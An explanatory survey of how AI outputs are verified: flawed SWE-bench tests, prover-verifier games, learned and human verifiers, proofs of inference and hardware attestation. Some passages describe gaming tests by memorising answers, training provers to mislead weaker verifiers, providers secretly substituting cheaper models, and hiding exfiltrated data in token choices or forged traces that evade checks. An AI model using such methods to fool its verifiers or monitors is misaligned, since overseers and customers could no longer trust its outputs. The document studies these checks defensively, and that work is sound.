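A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, uses such tests to decide whether a model has solved each task. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions, which is a failure of completeness. Faulty tests were most likely to turn up among the audited tasks, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it.

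Tests can also be unsound. Suppose the tests for a function that recognises primes use the inputs 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11. A program that answers yes for 2 and for every odd number passes all eight, but it classifies 9 as prime. A program that stores the eight expected answers also passes and may be wrong everywhere else. Keeping the tests secret rules out the second program but not the first. Random inputs would probably catch both, but like any spot check they can easily miss a program that is wrong on very few inputs.

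### Training a verifier against a prover

Training a learned checker on attempts to fool it can make it harder to fool. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this with a game between two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier sees a yes-or-no question and a message from the prover, and is rewarded for answering correctly. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

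The hope is that training ends at an equilibrium, where neither network gains by changing its strategy, and that the verifier's strategy there is complete and sound. Whether this works depends on the order in which three things happen: the prover chooses its strategy, the verifier chooses its strategy, and the question is revealed. Anil and colleagues analyse all eight possible orders, counting simultaneous choices:

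| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The question comes before the verifier's choice (four orders) | The verifier picks the rule "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right for this question, and learns nothing about checking |
| Prover, then verifier, then question | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Prover and verifier together, then question | A complete and sound system is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover |
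| Verifier first, question later (two orders) | The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound systems |

The second row follows from the prover's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. Suppose the right answer is yes half the time. If the messages carry no information, the verifier does best by setting p to 1/2 every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier set p to 0.99 for true claims and 0.01 for false ones, the prover's loss rises to about 2.3. A prover that moves first therefore minimizes its loss by sending messages that carry no information.

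When the verifier moves first, it has to choose a rule that works against whatever prover comes next, as in an ordinary proof system, where the verifier's program is fixed and public. If a perfect checking rule is available, the verifier can't do better than to adopt it. The theorem assumes that the verifier's options include a perfect rule that uses no randomness. Hammond and Adam-Day show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that without these restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium.

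### The stress test

Anil and colleagues tried the game on two small tasks. In one, the prover sees a single bit and sends one of sixteen symbols. It can send the symbol "1" only when the bit is 1, so a sound verifier should accept only that symbol. In the other, a 10 × 10 image of red and blue pixels contains one plus sign, and the verifier must identify its colour. The verifier can examine only part of the image, so the prover suggests where to look.

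For comparison, they also trained verifiers with cooperative provers, which are rewarded when the verifier is right. They then froze each verifier and attacked it both by training the prover further to get a yes and by adjusting the numbers in the prover's message with an optimizer. Every verifier still accepted all the true claims. The game-trained verifiers had a precision of 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 in the fourth, but the cooperatively trained ones had a precision of 0.0 in all four.

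Precision normally means the share of accepted claims that are true, so a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The captions call the same quantity specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which fits the numbers. On that reading, the cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every false claim.

A prover and verifier that cooperate can reach high accuracy by agreeing on a code in which one kind of message means yes and another means no. A dishonest prover can then send the message for yes every time. A developer who tested the verifier only with its cooperative partner would miss this problem, so Anil and colleagues warn against judging a verifier by its accuracy during training.

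The stress test is much stronger evidence than a false-acceptance rate on ordinary outputs, but it still depends on the attack. A stronger optimizer might find false proofs that the verifier would accept, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs may exist and be hard to find.

### Prover-verifier games with language models

Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the prover-verifier game to language models over several rounds of reinforcement learning. *Neural Interactive Proofs* reports that the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became more robust to attack. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that the training also made solutions easier to check for human raters with limited time. This is useful to anyone who has to read a model's reasoning, but it sets no limit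 on how often a rater will accept a wrong solution.

Hammond and Adam-Day changed the game so that the verifier can query the prover over several rounds and both networks' losses depend on the worst input instead of the average one. They proved that when the verifier moves first, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proof systems. Such an equilibrium is difficult to find because training has to cover the worst input, which no finite sample is sure to contain, and account for how the prover will respond to each change in the verifier's strategy. Their experiments used simpler training methods that don't guarantee that either requirement is met.

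In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten nodes each were the same up to relabelling. Hammond and Adam-Day limited the verifier so that it could not reliably solve the problem alone. With several rounds of questions, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Verifiers in the single-message game of Anil and colleagues did not improve, probably because the natural method requires asking the prover which node in one network matches a chosen node in the other.

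The second experiment was closer to practical use. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and GPT-4o was the prover, and the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a specification written in ordinary English. For each programming problem, the researchers took two solutions written by people and had a model insert a subtle bug into one, typically changing about seven characters. They kept only bugs that made the program fail at least one of the problem's tests. They then fine-tuned both models over eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier reached the right verdict.

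Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, about 11%, came from the question-and-answer protocol and from a version with two provers that cannot communicate. When the researchers ran each test item ten times, the two-prover version had the fewest items on which the verifier was wrong every time.

Some of the improvement may reflect a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone started out rejecting too often, and the choice of training conversations made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true label during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that the game trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, which might also make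 it better at misleading people.

### How many examples a learned verifier needs

Under stronger assumptions, one can prove some properties of a checker that has learned from examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that read a model's written reasoning one step at a time and decide whether each step follows from the previous ones. The learner has a set H of candidate verifiers, and the theory assumes that one of them is perfect.

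In the simplest version, the learner sees random pieces of reasoning, each with a label that gives the first faulty step, if any. It picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. A candidate that errs on at least a fraction ε of reasoning agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over all |H| candidates shows that

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to get an error rate below ε, except with probability δ. If a candidate is a rule with a description of 100 bits, there are 2^100 of them, and about 7,400 examples give an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence.

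But this guarantee covers only reasoning from the same distribution as the examples. If the verifier rejects step 5, a model will naturally rewrite that step and try again. The verifier's feedback thus shifts the reasoning to a different distribution.

Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a stronger goal, in which the verifier must reject all faulty reasoning on most problems, however the model produced it. Meeting this goal takes no more examples than before if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them. Any other solution has a first step where it departs from the correct ones, so the learner can list every possible such step and use each as a negative example.

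However, the verifier rejects any valid solution missing from the list. If each problem has a single listed solution and few possible steps at each point, verification is also no easier than solving the problem, because the verifier alone is enough to find the solution. One can try each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then do the same for the second step, and so on.

Problems in ordinary language usually have many correct solutions, and the learner may see just one of them, picked at random. In the worst case, the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to |H|, which is infeasible with 2^100 candidates. This happens, for example, when the possible solutions fall into |H| groups and each candidate accepts every group except one. Each correct solution the learner sees then rules out only one candidate. A verifier that accepts even half of the correct solutions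 must accept solutions from many groups it has never seen, and one of those may be the group of incorrect solutions.

Some sets of candidates are much easier for the learner. If each candidate allows a certain subset of n axioms, the learner can reject any axiom it hasn't already seen in a correct solution. It then never accepts a forbidden axiom, and the number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to n.

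### Using a learned verifier to improve a weak model

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the reasoning comes from a fixed distribution. The learner judges pieces of reasoning one at a time, in any order, and an expert then reveals the first faulty step. The theory counts the learner's soundness mistakes, where it accepts a faulty step, and its completeness mistakes, where it rejects a valid one.

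If both kinds count equally, the learner can go with the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a million candidates allow at most 19 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a faulty step can accept only when all the remaining candidates agree, and each mistake may eliminate just one. Balcan and colleagues give an upper limit for the cases in between, which works out as follows for a million candidates:

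| Soundness mistakes allowed | Upper limit on mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

The classical protocols get absolute soundness from a mathematical proof, but it is very hard to learn from examples. Allowing even one soundness mistake makes learning much easier.

A verifier of this kind can greatly improve a weak model. Suppose a model proposes a correct next step half the time and a solution has 20 steps. Its chance of getting them all right in one attempt is about one in a million. With a perfect verifier, one can sample up to eleven proposals at each step and continue from the first that passes. The chance of running out of proposals at any step is then below 1%, and the whole solution takes at most 220 proposals. Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this for imperfect learned verifiers. The combined system outputs either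 a solution or "I don't know", and the verifier's soundness mistakes during training determine the limit on how often its solutions are wrong. Several models can also take turns proposing steps, as long as at least one has a reasonable chance of being right at each step.

The verifier needs to train on conversations shaped by its own decisions. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that behaves well until the verifier wrongly rejects a valid step, and then often proposes a particular faulty step. Records of the model working with a perfect verifier almost never contain that faulty step, because a perfect verifier never rejects a valid one. A verifier trained only on such records can have a much higher soundness error than one trained interactively on the same number of examples.

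Even with interactive training, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee than the soundness of an interactive proof. It covers a fixed model or group of models on problems from a fixed distribution. The models can react to the verifier's feedback within a conversation, but if a developer later trains a new model to get past the verifier, the theorem doesn't cover that model. It also assumes that the candidate verifiers include a perfect one, and nobody knows how to confirm this for a neural network that judges reasoning in ordinary language.

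### People as verifiers

Even a sound protocol can fail if the person doing the checking carries it out incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes this possibility in its error bounds. Suppose a check done correctly passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person does the check correctly with probability at least c. If every check done incorrectly passes, a false claim passes a round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).

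If a person carries out a check like Freivalds', with q = 1/2, correctly 90% of the time, a false claim passes each round with probability at most 0.55. The person therefore needs six passes in a row to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%. But a true claim also has to pass all six rounds. If the model gives an adequate response 95% of the time, the theory guarantees only about a 39% chance that the person accepts a true claim. If both reliabilities rise to 99%, five rounds are enough and the guarantee rises to 90%.

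The paper's main example suits this method less well. A model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks requirements drawn at random from a complete list. If one of 20 requirements fails, each random check finds it with probability 1/20, so even an organizer who never makes a mistake needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Checking every requirement once would take 20.

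The paper calls the conditions on the person the effective verifier assumption. The limits on false passes and on human error must be known in advance, and there must be enough rounds to reach the required confidence. The limit on human error must also hold whatever the model has just written, so a person's average error rate on typical material is not enough, for the same reason that a judge's average false-acceptance rate is not.

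Studies the paper cites suggest that this assumption is demanding. Si and colleagues (2024) found that language models' explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), a single adviser argued for a wrong answer half the time, and many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Splitting the work into small checks may not solve this. When Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each judge only one step of an argument, the judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

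### When the rounds are not independent

An earlier version of the theory assumed that rounds were independent, so that the chance of fooling the verifier T times was at most q^T, where q bounds the chance of fooling it once. This calculation can be badly wrong because real judges have blind spots. Imagine a judge that always passes 10% of false claims and catches each of the others half the time in every round. The first round passes 55% of false claims on average. Multiplying as if the rounds were independent predicts that 0.25% would survive ten rounds. In fact about 10% would, because the judge passes the claims in its blind spot every time.

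The new theorem in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires the limit on the chance of a false pass to hold in every round for each false claim, given everything that has happened so far. The rounds need not be independent. The verifier keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each pass divides the score by that round's limit, a failure ends the review, and the verifier accepts when the score reaches 1/δ. For a false claim, the expected score never rises from one round to the next, so by a standard result the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays games that are never in his favour has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty dollars.

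The judge with the blind spot fails this condition because it passes some claims with probability 1 in every round. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about that judge, however many rounds it uses. A person can still ask follow-up questions that depend on the model's answers, as long as each round has a fixed probability of using a random check with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

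### Language models as verifiers

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested the same kind of conversation between two ordinary language models with no special training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the claim that looks weakest, for up to twelve rounds. The system reports only answers that the verifier accepts and the prover has not revised.

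The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set from many academic fields. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the system reported answers to 77% of the GPQA questions, and 84.2% of those were right. Only 52.2% of the remaining answers were right, so the verdict carried real information. One can estimate from the published rates how often the verifier accepted right and wrong answers without revision:

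| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 39% |

The 5% in the second row comes from about two wrong answers out of 44, so it is a rough estimate. On the harder questions, Haiku was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. They describe the loss of the accuracy gap as a warning sign that needs no answer key, but computing the gap requires knowing which answers were right, so a user with new questions would not see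 the warning.

A simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times and reporting only unanimous answers, did at least as well on GPQA. It covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. The conversation with Haiku needed about three model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and on the 54% of questions where both methods gave a confident answer, 96.3% of the answers were right.

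These rates all describe a prover that defends the answer it considers best. Sedoc and colleagues make no claim about a prover that tries to exploit the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds two tests in which the prover was told to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. But unlike the provers in the stress test by Anil and colleagues, those provers had not been trained against the verifier.

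## Proving that a stated model produced the output

The checks so far test whether an answer is right. A customer who uses a model over the internet may also want to know whether the advertised model produced the answer. A proof of inference can establish this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the computation, W the model's weights, x the prompt, r a random seed and y the output. The provider fixes W in advance by publishing a commitment, a short string that it can't later match to different weights.

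As in Bob's case, the output y can be false even when the proof is valid, because the stated model may have produced a wrong answer. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) prove that a stated reward model, which rates other models' answers during training, produced a given score. They state that their proofs don't show that a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

### Who needs to know which model answered

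Large models are expensive to run, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) points out that a provider can cut costs by secretly serving a smaller one. The provider can also quantize the advertised model more heavily, rounding its weights to fewer bits. The customer usually can't tell from the reply.

Outside evaluators need to know that the model they tested is the one the public gets. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions providers that show auditors an unbiased model and serve customers a biased one, or that swap in a version without its safety training. A regulator that allows only approved models also needs to know which model is in use. Rival states that agree to slow down AI development, the case considered in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), would each have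 to check what the other's data centres are running.

A commitment identifies a set of weights, not a product name. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file. If they are secret, a provider could commit to a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and all its proofs would still pass. An evaluator can demand proofs during testing and publish the commitment with the results, so that customers can check their own replies against it.

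The proof must also identify the request it belongs to. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary inference proof and changed the accompanying details in six ways, and the proof stayed valid each time. Their system rejects all six changes. Without such a check, a provider could attach an old score to a new request.

### From a network to a proof

Most systems for large models follow roughly these steps:

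1. The provider hashes the weights into a commitment and publishes it.
2. It rewrites the model so that every step uses whole numbers, runs it on the prompt, and commits to the intermediate values.
3. It proves the matrix multiplications with sumcheck and the remaining steps with table lookups, usually working back from the output to the input.
4. This leaves a few claims about the committed weights and values, which it proves by opening the commitments at random points.
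5. It derives the verifier's challenges by hashing, as in Micali's method, so the proof is a single message.
6. The customer checks this message against the published commitment, the prompt and the reply.

As in sumcheck, the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so an equation can hold modulo p without holding over the integers. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2^31 because graphics processors (GPUs) compute quickly with numbers of that size. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, which leaves little room below p, so the system needs a proven bound for every equation.

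Rounding needs similar care. Suppose the model divides 1,000 by 256 and rounds down. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the verifier checks that 1,000 = 256q + r. The correct values are q = 3 and r = 232, but q = 5 and r = −280 also satisfy the equation, so the prover has to show that r lies between 0 and 255. The prover also has to show that q is small, because any number can be divided exactly by 256 modulo p, so every r has a q that satisfies the equation.

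For functions such as exponentials, the protocol fixes a table that lists the correct output for every allowed input. A lookup argument then proves that each input-output pair the prover used is in the table. The lookup argument in *Sable* counts uses modulo p, so a false pair used exactly p times would count as zero. Running a 32-billion-parameter model on 16,384 tokens takes about 7 × 10^11 lookups, which is hundreds of times larger than p. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into batches of at most 2^30, so that no pair can occur p times in a batch.

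### What a proof costs

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that in 2024 the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Newer systems handle much larger models. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's main measurements, and Solberg adds that it proves requests in batches of 24. The zkLLM row in the table below comes from a later test by Anchuri and colleagues.

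| System | Model | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Verifying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | RTX 3090 | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s on one CPU core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token), 1,024 tokens | H100 | About 9 s per request, or 220 s per batch | 19 MB | 17 s on 24 CPU threads, 21 s on one |

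Proofs for smaller models are not always faster to produce. Liao and colleagues needed between 50 and 206 seconds for reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and auditors needed 2 to 5 seconds to check the results. Xia and colleagues also list 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model from the company Attestable, but the only source for this figure is the company's blog.

The provider does most of the extra computation. Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens through the model, and proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. FlashProve uses about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. It also needs 39 minutes of preparation for each model, and that preparation covers about 16 million requests.

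A provider could instead record its replies and prove only a random 1% of them, chosen by customers afterwards. At these overheads, proving that 1% would still add between 40% and 95% to its computing bill.

Checking a proof saves the customer hardware more than time. Solberg's figures imply that running the model on the 4,096 tokens takes about two seconds on the GPU that made the proof. A customer with this GPU and the weights could therefore check the reply faster by re-running the model than by checking the proof, which takes 19 seconds. But running the model requires about 2.6 × 10^14 operations, which would take about 44 minutes on a single CPU core that performs 10^11 operations a second. For very small computations, a proof may not save the verifier anything. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), checking the proof for one block of a transformer took 0.21 seconds,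 and replaying the block took 0.09 seconds.

Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2^−103 for the interactive protocol, treating the hash function as random. This is negligible compared with the risk of a programming mistake. The FlashProve team proved its protocol sound in Lean and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements the theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier has no such proof, although it gave the same results as the Lean verifier on every test. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

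A proof that a stated model produced an output does not necessarily keep the model's weights secret. *Sable* is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so *Sable* suits open models. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes to generate could leak information about the weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

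### The model in the proof and the model in use

These proofs cover an integer version of the model, but providers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each value to a fixed number of significant digits. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard set of Wikipedia text. The effect on usefulness seems smaller, since the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics.

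Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the floating-point model at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match everywhere less than once in a thousand times, even at the lower rate. Consistent with this estimate, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider therefore has to serve the integer version for its replies to pass an exact check.

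Proofs also differ in how much of the reply they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. *Sable* covers every generated token, the decision to stop and the sampling, which uses a seed derived partly from a number the customer supplies. This comparison comes from Solberg, who developed *Sable*.

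### Checking random paths through the network

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the proving cost by checking only a few steps of the computation. Their protocol uses the execution trace, which lists the value of every neuron during the run:

1. The provider runs the model, hashes the trace into a commitment, and sends this with the output.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer, then a random one among those that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
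3. For each neuron on this path, the provider reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. It also sends hashes that link all of these to the commitments.
4. The verifier recomputes each neuron on the path from its revealed inputs and rejects if any value is wrong.

Checking scattered neurons would work less well than checking a path because similar models differ mainly in their late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always includes late layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

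For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds on the machine where zkLLM took 388 seconds. Verification took 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB, and reveals some of the weights.

This speed depends on a statistical assumption called trace separation. When a model, a substitute and a prompt are drawn from given distributions and the two outputs differ by more than a set amount, the traces must also differ by more than a set amount, except with probability ε_sep. If the path test misses a trace that far off with probability at most ε_tst, a substitution passes with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst. Anchuri and colleagues call this guarantee other-model soundness. It covers only a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace.

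They tested the assumption on two pairs of models. The first pair was two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 photographs of dogs, with 50 random paths for each, the average difference along a path never fell below 0.070. The second pair was the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights are very similar. Over 25 pieces of text, the average difference rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

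These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the published formula doesn't measure quite what the verifier checks. It compares the true model's values with those its weights would produce from the substitute's activations. The verifier doesn't have the true model's trace, so it can only check whether the revealed values are consistent with one another. A provider could change one neuron and compute everything after it correctly. The resulting trace might be far from the true one, but only the changed neuron would fail the check.

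The same problem affects the tests in which Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces. In about 3.5 million path evaluations on Llama-2-7B, forgeries made by gradient descent never came closer than 0.373 to the true values. Gradient descent therefore failed to reconstruct the true trace, but a cheating provider only needs a trace that is consistent on most paths.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If a layer has N neurons and the provider changes one, a random path passes through that neuron with probability 1/N. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change. By then it would have visited about 95% of the neurons and received nearly all of the layer's weights. Soundness against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for language models.

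The method is better suited to catching a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model without an elaborate plan to hide it. Even if each check caught the substitution only one time in ten, 29 independent checks would expose it with probability above 95%, and a large penalty could deter the provider. The verifier has to choose the path after the provider commits. If the path were derived by hashing, the provider could retry in private until it got a path that hid the substitution, as a cheating prover can with Micali's arguments.

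### Re-running a sample of requests

A verifier that has the weights can also run the model again on a random sample of requests and compare the replies. This easily catches a provider that often substitutes another model, but usually misses one that rarely does. The provider only has to keep records and commit to them before it learns which requests the verifier will choose. The verifier has to run full inference on the sample and needs hardware that can hold the model. If the weights are secret, a third party that both sides trust has to do the re-run.

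The main difficulty is that honest runs can differ. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on its software and on how many requests it handles at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change every later token.

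One remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) describes batch-invariant computation, in which the result for one request doesn't depend on the others processed with it. Its own method generates tokens in the usual way, checks them with a repeatable computation, and rolls back if the two disagree. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper by the developers of a verification service, describes inference in which all honest runs agree to the last bit. The verifier can then settle a dispute by testing for equality, but it has to use the same hardware architecture as the provider.

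The alternative is to measure the differences and tolerate small ones. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the verifier share the sampling seed, so an honest re-run should select nearly the same tokens. The method detects a model quantized to 4 bits within about 300 tokens and adds no overhead for the provider. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures the distance between the provider's run and an idealized full-precision run. Rounding noise produces a stable spread of small distances, while substituting another model or quantizing heavily produces larger ones. Both methods need a threshold, and a deviation smaller than the noise can pass.

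Even small tolerances may matter to parties to an international agreement. Suppose an honest re-run could produce either of two tokens at 2% of positions. A data centre's operator could hide one bit in each of those choices, or about 2.5 kB in a million tokens, and so send out the results of forbidden work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to limit this leak. The verifier records commitments to all network traffic and challenges the operator to show that randomly chosen outputs are predictable from permitted computations. More accurate predictions leave less room for hidden data.

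*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a similar arrangement, in which inspectors choose past records at random and the two sides re-run them in a secure environment. The inspectors rely on this environment to report the results accurately, and the other side relies on it to reveal nothing else. Under the proposal, zero-knowledge proofs would replace re-running if they become practical.

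If the verifier can't run the model, it can send the same request to two competing providers. When their answers differ, the providers can use repeated halving, as in debate, to find the first step on which they disagree, and the verifier checks that step. Anchuri and colleagues give a protocol of this kind. It assumes that at least one provider is honest, and the customer has to pay for two runs.

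### Trusting the chip

Hardware attestation relies on a secret signing key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and checks that the hash matches the software they expect. That software can then hash the model's weights and sign each reply.

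Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, because the model runs normally and the chip only adds protection and signatures. The provider pays for suitable chips and does a modest amount of extra work, and the customer checks a few signatures. Someone also has to inspect the software, because a program can have the correct hash and still serve the wrong model.

Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Unlike a proof system, it has no calculated soundness error. If an attacker extracts the key from one chip, they can sign false statements about any model, and the customer's check will pass every time. A business that already trusts the manufacturer with its data may accept this risk, but a government is less likely to when its rival makes the chips or could have tampered with them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report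 from Oxford, considers simple, purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre verified by both sides. It estimates that such a scheme could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

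## Auditing a model's average behaviour when its owner is not trusted

Knowing which model is answering helps a customer only if someone has measured how well that model performs. Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a model that reads chest X-rays, and the seller claims it is right on 80% of images. The hospital can audit this claim on its own by drawing images at random from its patients, having a radiologist label each one, and counting how often the model agrees with the label.

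If the true rate is near 80%, the hospital needs about 6,100 labelled images to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. At ten minutes per image, this would take the radiologist about 1,000 hours. In general, estimating a rate to within g takes about 1/g² labelled examples, so halving g quadruples the work. Like Bob's benchmark score, the estimate doesn't show whether the model has read a particular X-ray correctly.

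The seller could do much of this work, since it probably has more data and staff than the hospital, but it also has a reason to lie. How much an untrusted seller can help depends on the exact claim and on whether the hospital is short of images, labels or computing time.

### Checking that a model is nearly the best of its kind

The hospital may also want to know whether 80% accuracy is good. A 20% error rate could be the best anyone can do with blurry images, or it could be poor. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification to check claims about how a model's error compares with the best achievable. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning from examples.

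The claim concerns a class H of possible models, such as all rules that diagnose a disease when a blood test reaches some cut-off. The seller claims that its model h satisfies

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where L(h) is the model's error rate on the buyer's distribution and L(H) is the lowest error rate in the class. The protocol must have two properties:

- Completeness: with an honest seller, the buyer accepts a model that satisfies the inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ.
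- Soundness: whatever the seller does, the buyer either rejects or accepts a model that satisfies the inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The buyer should also need less data than it would to train a model itself. This is easy if the buyer knows that some model in the class makes no errors. Then L(H) is zero, and the buyer only has to measure the error rate of h, which takes about 1/ε² examples however complicated the class is. But the number of examples needed for training grows with the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way.

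Usually the buyer doesn't know L(H), and testing one model can't reveal it. The seller has to show that every other model in the class also makes many errors. For cut-off rules, the seller can do this with two numbers. Suppose 8% of patients are sick but have a reading below 50, and another 8% are healthy but have a reading of 50 or more. The seller's cut-off of 50 misdiagnoses both groups, which make up 16% of patients. Any lower cut-off still misdiagnoses the whole healthy group, and any higher one still misdiagnoses the whole sick group. So no cut-off has an error rate below 8%, and the seller's rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best one.

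The seller can look for a cut-off where the two groups are equal in size, because raising the cut-off enlarges the first group and shrinks the second. The buyer then checks the two percentages on a small sample. This proves a slightly weaker claim than the inequality above, with 2L(H) in place of L(H).

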